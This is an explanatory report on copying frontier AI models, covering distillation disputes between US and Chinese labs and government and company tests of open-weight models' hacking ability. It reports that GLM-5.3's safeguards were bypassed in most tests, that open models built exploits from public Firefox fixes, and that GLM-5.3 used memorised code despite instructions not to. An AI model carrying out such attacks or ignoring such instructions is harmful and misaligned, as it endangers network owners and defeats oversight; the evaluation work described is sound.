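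A published method also saves money, because the copier can skip expensive trials. Black and colleagues could not afford to test different settings at full size, so they estimated theirs from those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, though they admitted that the results were almost certainly not the best for their model. Meta's team largely followed the same paper. But withholding a method gives limited protection once people have seen the result. Black and colleagues argue that the most important thing to know was that making language models larger worked at all, and that the details were easy to replace. The case of o1 supports this, since DeepSeek had only a general description of the training and evidence that it worked.

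Data matter partly because developers rarely publish them. Black and colleagues call the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in their comparison with GPT-3. The effect of training data is easy to see in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, BLOOM solved 15.5% at the first attempt and GPT-NeoX-20B 15.4%, although BLOOM had almost nine times as many weights. *BLOOM* reports that Codex, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained further on code, solved 28.8%. AlphaFold 3 was easier to reproduce in this respect because much of its training data came from a public archive of protein structures.

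Know-how is harder to measure, but records of what went wrong during training show where it was lacking. Zhang and colleagues at Meta restarted the OPT-175B run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. At times the model also stopped improving and its error shot up, so they had to go back to an earlier copy and train more slowly from there. EleutherAI found a coding error in GPT-NeoX-20B too late to start again, though later tests suggested it did no harm.

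Other mistakes had serious consequences. BLOOM's developers first tried to train a 104-billion-weight model on V100s, using a 16-bit number format that can't represent very large values, and training broke down irreversibly. The problem disappeared in the final run, which used A100s and a 16-bit format with a wider range. RedPajama's developers, whose supercomputer also had V100s, blamed the same format for part of their model's shortfall. This may explain why OpenLLaMA did better with the same data.

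Practical knowledge about training large models spreads when developers publish it. Meta and BLOOM's developers both published logbooks of their training runs, Meta's for OPT-175B. The training code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM included NVIDIA's free Megatron software, which splits a model across many GPUs.

### Old targets become cheap

The cost of reproducing the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, has fallen sharply. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the $20 copy in May 2024, and programmers have since competed to reach the same level faster on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer H100 GPUs. They had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. At about $24 an hour for the server, the cost of a run fell from $18 to under 60 cents.

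METR attributes most of this progress to published work. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Techniques they adapted made it a further 3 times faster, and those they invented made it a further 1.6 times faster.

The full-size GPT-2 has also become cheap to match. Karpathy estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it. In January 2026 he trained a model that beat its score, which took three hours and cost about $73, as Willison (2026) reported. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

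GPT-3 is following, but it started from a much higher price. Training cost rises roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. In 2024 Karpathy put the cost of a 350-million-weight GPT-3 at about $2,000, according to Willison. The full model has 500 times as many weights and learned from the same number of tokens, so at the same rate it would have cost

$2,000 × 500 = $1 million

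without counting failed runs. A company can easily afford that, but most university groups cannot.

Newer models are much larger undertakings. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 0.3 trillion tokens. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion weights for each token and learned from 28.5 trillion:

(40 × 28.5) ÷ (175 × 0.3) ≈ 22

GLM-5 needed about 22 times as much arithmetic as GPT-3 for the first stage of training alone. As old models become cheaper to copy, developers spend more on new ones, so a group with a fixed budget can fall further behind the frontier even while its models improve. Not all the savings found with small models carry over to large ones. METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion. Some techniques do transfer, such as Muon, a method of adjusting the weights that a GPT-2 contestant invented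 and that Moonshot AI and Z.ai later used in large models.

### Guesses at Claude Mythos

The most prominent restricted model in 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and at least one public project, OpenMythos, is presented as a reconstruction of it. OpenMythos prepares the text, runs it through the same layers repeatedly, and then produces the output. More passes through these layers allow more computation on a hard problem without adding weights, as TechBriefly explains.

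Anthropic has not confirmed any of this. The project's disclaimer, quoted in *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact*, describes OpenMythos as a "theoretical reconstruction based solely on publicly available research and speculation". OpenMythos has not matched any of Mythos's measured abilities, and even a correct design would not be enough to match them. Leahy had far more information about GPT-2 in 2019, and his copy was still much weaker than the original.

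An open-weight model could also match Mythos without resembling it inside. DeepSeek did not know how o1 was built when it trained R1.

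## Can a closed model be copied through its API?

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. By September 2026 the US government had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of sending American models millions of requests and training their own models on the answers.

This would copy what a model can do. Copying its weights is a separate problem, and the 2026 dispute is about models' answers, not their weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered only a small part of some commercial models' weights through an API. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

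### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who owns the teacher can see the probability it gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "cat" with probability 0.6, "dog" with 0.3 and "fox" with 0.1. If the student gives those words the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, training adjusts its weights to reduce

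−(0.6 × ln *a* + 0.3 × ln *b* + 0.1 × ln *c*)

This is smallest when the student's probabilities are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A customer of a closed model usually receives only the chosen word. If that word is "cat", the student learns to raise *a* but doesn't learn that "dog" was a better second choice than "fox". An outsider's model therefore learns less from each answer, though it can still learn a lot from a long answer that shows its working.

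Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. DeepSeek did this with R1. Researchers also publish work based on other companies' models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes several cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models.

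A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can use it many times. Distillation is not illegal, but it can break a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to its Claude models in China. The American complaint is about permission and scale, since nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself.

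### What the first imitations learned

Stanford University's Alpaca, released in March 2023, was an early sign that imitating a closed model could be cheap. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's smallest LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model. Other groups used ChatGPT's answers in the same way, and the developers of one imitation, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

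Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

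The imitations did poorly on tests with right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA scored 20 before the extra training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. LLaMA had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before the training, it used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. The share of its answers written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers with little time and no expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident, tidy answer for a correct one.

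Copying a single skill worked better. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA model only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. That closed

(27 − 20) ÷ (31 − 20) = 64%

of the gap to ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the base model limits how good an imitation can be, because a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. They expected that a developer could easily imitate a rival's model if its own base model was equally good. LLaMA was far behind ChatGPT in 2023, but by 2026 several Chinese companies had strong base models, so the poor results of 2023 are a weak guide to what those companies could gain from imitation. They had also tried only the simplest method, training on the closed model's answers, and warned that other methods might work better.

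### Anthropic's figures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, a Shanghai company, of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American technology and national security think tank, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts.

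| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

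DeepSeek, the best known of the companies, accounts for less than 1% of the February total, but the number of exchanges is a crude measure of their value. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student improves through its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's text. Gudibande and colleagues did not test this method.

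Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution, which it based on technical records of the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so the finding serves its interests. But other developers reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Google reported a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

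If Anthropic's records are sound, they show who sent the requests, but much less about how far the answers improved the finished models. If an average exchange contained roughly 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 28.5 trillion on which Z.ai trained GLM-5. That is far too little to replace the first stage of training, but a great deal for post-training, where developers use much less data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, only twice the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used.

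### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies allege that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the extraction.

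The agencies go further than Anthropic did in February. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also list the American models that each company allegedly used, so readers can check the claims against public release dates.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and its base model, V3, but DeepSeek could not have bought access to three of them in that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 the same month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

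The list fits even worse with the first release of R1, in January 2025. Every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on it came out after that, starting with Claude 3.7 in February. That leaves only some of the GPT-4 models as possible teachers for R1, and o1, which R1 nearly matched, is not on the list.

The agencies may simply have used the names V3 and R1 to include the improved versions that DeepSeek published during 2025, or they may have given the wrong end date for the campaign. Either way, most of the models on the list cannot have contributed to the R1 that drew so much attention in January 2025. The same timing problem weakens the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's original report on V3, which predates R1. The agencies also do not estimate what the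 missing data cost.

Other entries mix different kinds of conduct. Moonshot AI's list includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but that model has open weights, so a company can learn from it without using OpenAI's API. The MiniMax entry includes its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their own software development. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but writing software with it is not distillation.

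The advisory's errors do not clear the six companies. Anthropic's account of who sent the requests does not depend on the advisory's dates, and the Chinese papers confirm that researchers in China trained models on the outputs of American ones. But the advisory is poor evidence of which American model contributed to which Chinese one, particularly for R1. Such errors could also affect ordinary customers. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and The Next Web observes that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers with no way of knowing it.

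The case of Kimi K3 is more recent and just as disputed. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The agencies repeated the charge in September. Technical innovations would not rule out distillation, since a company can design a new kind of model and still train it partly on another model's answers.

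### How China and the companies replied

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after its publication. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease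 about China's progress, especially its open models.

The ministry is right that borrowing goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. But Chinese companies chose to publish those models, usually under licences that allow such use. The American accusation is that Chinese companies used models without such permission. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, does not address that point or the fraudulent accounts.

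Chinese officials had been less combative in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

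The same official said the US government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

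The timing gives Washington's view only limited support. SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 26 points in September 2023 and by only 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared. The gap grew to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 163.

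The earliest date the agencies can establish for the campaigns is late 2024. If they began then, distillation could have contributed only to the last part of the gap's fall from 26 points to 3. The gap widened during most of 2025, when several of the alleged campaigns were running. It might have widened more without them, and earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, so the figures cannot settle whether distillation narrowed the gap. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing does not show what caused it, and acknowledges real Chinese gains in engineering.

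Training the same base model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, would directly test the claim that distillation is the main cause. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models. Until one of them does, or a former employee publishes its internal results, the claim remains a judgement about what happened inside those companies.

### Can a student beat its teacher?

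In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, Kratsios wrote that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). He said they only appear to match it on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost.

The next day, Noah Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held. He had tested models on ten tasks that required finding and exploiting software flaws. His team had discovered the flaws itself and kept them private, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which people alleged was a distillation of Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 on this test and on many public benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6, and a small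 Qwen model that can run on a laptop in compressed form beat it on some of the tasks.

Lebovic noted that his test covered one field, and he did not consider the small Qwen model a general replacement for Opus. Two newer American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, beat GLM-5.1. An earlier Qwen model had done very badly on his test despite good scores on public benchmarks, which matches what Kratsios described.

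The argument also depends on the allegation that Z.ai distilled Opus 4.6. If it did not, GLM-5.1's success shows that a Chinese company can build a good model, but is not evidence about distilled models. But an American official who cites GLM-5.1 as a product of distillation cannot easily claim that distilled models are always inferior.

The method doesn't rule out such a result. Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to be a rough ceiling for a student that only imitates. But a company that also runs reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards the student for being right, even when the teacher would have been wrong. It can also combine answers from several teachers, each strong in a different field. The memorandum may therefore be right about most abilities but wrong about those a company has worked on hardest.

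A distilled model can surpass last year's teacher model without leading the field, though. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained on o1's answers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### Do safeguards carry over?

Anthropic claimed that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, but published no test results to support this. In 2023, however, Gudibande and colleagues had found that the more of ChatGPT's answers their models learned from, the less toxic the models' output became, because they had learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. But the test measured offensive language, and a model that avoids insults may still help someone plan an attack.

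The two views are compatible, because a student model can learn to refuse only from examples that contain refusals. The conversations people had shared online included plenty of them. The requests that Anthropic described in 2026 concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, which seldom call for a refusal, so a student trained on the answers would have learned those skills but few of the limits on their use.

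A distiller can also give the student model different limits from the teacher's. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. The White House has also raised a concern about political content, separate from weapons or cyberattacks. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios warned that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

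Some safeguards cannot pass to a student model. For example, a provider may run a separate filter that checks requests before they reach the model. The student may learn to imitate the filter's refusals, but its developer does not receive the filter and would have to build one.

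## What can open models do in a cyberattack, and how far behind closed ones are they?

Anthropic alleged that Chinese companies had copied Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and tool use, which a model also needs to break into computers. By October 2026, one open-weight model had taken over a small simulated company network without human help, and another had written working exploits for a current web browser. Closed models had done similar things some months earlier. Governments and researchers try to measure this delay because defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model unsupervised.

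### From a flaw to an attack

Breaking into an organisation usually takes several steps. An attacker first needs a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that an outsider can misuse. Triggering it may only crash the program, so the attacker has to develop an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Modern software has several layers of protection, so an exploit often has to combine flaws. The attacker then has to move from the first computer to others on the network that hold valuable data or run important systems, ideally without setting off an alarm. From there, they can steal the data or shut the systems down.

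Attackers often don't need to find a new flaw, and an attacker with a stolen password may not need any flaw. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

A model can be good at one step of a cyberattack and poor at another. Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Claude Mythos separates discovering flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic worried most about exploits when it tested Mythos Preview, the version it announced in April 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn a flaw into partial control of a program and then combine several such results into a complete attack.

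### What the tests measure

CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and the model has to produce an input that triggers it. As the technology firm noze points out in *GLM-5.3*, this doesn't test whether the model can find flaws, though news reports often describe it that way. *GLM-5.3* also reports that when CyberGym's developers looked for unknown flaws, they got 759 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only nine new flaws.

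ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests the next step, exploiting a flaw. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark awards up to 16 marks per flaw, for stages ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. The score is the share of available marks a model earns, so a model could score 50% without ever gaining full control.

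To test the later steps, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for triggering an alert. A model that finishes it can plan and carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but might fail against a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

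### How testers turn scores into months

The simplest way to calculate the gap between open and closed models is to find the closed model that an open one matches and count the months between their releases. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on AISI's short tasks, so it was four months behind on those tasks.

Two models rarely have the same score, though, and the best closed models come out months apart, so the same results can give different gaps. Suppose the best closed model scores 1,000 points on 1 January, a new one scores 1,100 on 1 April, and an open model released on 1 August scores 1,050. The gap is seven months if measured from the January model and four months if measured from the April one. If closed models improved steadily between January and April, they reached 1,050 in mid-February, which makes the gap five and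 a half months.

A single test may also favour a model whose developer trained it for that kind of task, so some testers combine several tests into one score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, which puts models on the same scale even if they took partly different tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If model A is *d* points ahead of model B, then

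odds for A = odds for B × 10^(*d*/400)

If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead solves it 91% of the time (10 to 1), and a model 200 points ahead solves it 76% of the time (about 3.2 to 1).

### The British and American tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and the exploitation of websites. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight needed more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5,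 which was five months older.

The gap was wider on The Last Ones. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to get past a step or because it loses track of a long plan.

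AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This estimate fits the best open model better than open models in general. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was new.

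The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker could buy about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs only help if some get past the point where the model usually stalls.

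AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adapt its setup to get the best out of them. It also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. But a model only four months behind can still be much weaker than the newest closed models, particularly after a jump like the one in April. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On a set of security puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, ahead of Mythos Preview at 65.6% and GLM-5.2 at 39.3%.

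The tests also differed on GLM-5.2's safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit. The difference probably comes from the wording of the tasks. Security professionals also write exploits to test their own systems, so a request for one does not show what the user intends.

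### Kimi K3 completes the simulated network

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before the second date. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

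On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to.

The best closed models completed the attack on the simulated network in six or seven of ten runs. Kimi K3's single success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate is 10%, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Failed runs in the simulation cost only money, so an unreliable model can do nearly as well as a reliable one if it is cheap enough to run many times, but in a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

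UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the provider's outer safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do. Customers normally use these models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful to a criminal without special access. The published gaps don't account for how much of each model's ability an attacker can use.

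### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

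In a section of its model card headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai says the model's hacking skills developed faster than the company expected. But according to Axios, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

In *GLM-5.3*, the German news site KIberblick compares the scores on the model card. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from GLM-5.2's 77.2 and just ahead of Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). These top three scores are so close that they hardly distinguish the models. The more important change was on ExploitBench, where the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, though GLM-5.3 still trailed both American models.

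Z.ai measured these scores itself, but government tests of GLM-5.2 provide a partial check. Z.ai reported 24.4 on ExploitBench for that model, and the government testers measured 21.4 in one assessment and 24 in another. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 is therefore probably roughly accurate. That score is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months earlier.

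Because the gains came from post-training alone, a developer with a strong base model can more than double its ExploitBench score in two months. That speed matters for forecasts of the gap between open and closed models.

Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and fine-tuning can undo it. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model. The two weeks gave its partners a short head start but could do little to make the published weights safer.

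Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and offered to scan open-source projects. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by publicly warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier.

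The company announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, three days after the date on the model's Hugging Face page. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *GLM-5.3*, the licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. It requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. The review requirement covers the largest cloud companies, but not small hosting companies or individual hackers.

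### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's analysis twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help.

*GLM-5.3*, a post on the web host Donweb's blog, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, and chance alone would often produce a difference that small if the attempts were independent. The two models therefore did about equally well on this test, though both failed in most attempts.

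Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview, so its conclusions support its business and that decision. It also designed the tests and ran them on its own models. But its comparison on exploits is unflattering to Anthropic, because it means a competitor nearly caught up with Mythos Preview within five months. Testers who don't sell models also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to stop them.

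Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3's published weights through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, which required it to recover from failed approaches and coordinate work across several simulated computers. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. Its earlier evaluation, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks.

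Irregular also found a problem that affects other tests. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model used code memorized from training. Comparing an altered program with a memorized original is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

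Memory explains only part of the result. In some runs it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, and Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memory therefore affects the scores of both open and closed models, and it changes the gap between them only if one group has memorised more. It also makes high scores on public code a poor guide to how a model would perform on a company's private software.

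### From published repair to working exploit

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes experiments on the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser's code in public, so anyone can read a fix and learn where the flaw is before the next version comes out.

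The three researchers and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version appeared. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Safeguards never stopped the work, even when the researchers used Z.ai's own service.

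Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 because the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment and try out their methods. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but could then attack one version after another at the lower price.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, so reading published fixes was not enough. The model worked out by itself how to combine the two flaws. Because it needed both, keeping the fixes private until release would have made these attacks harder. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder.

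The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome with GLM-5.3, but it failed. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed.

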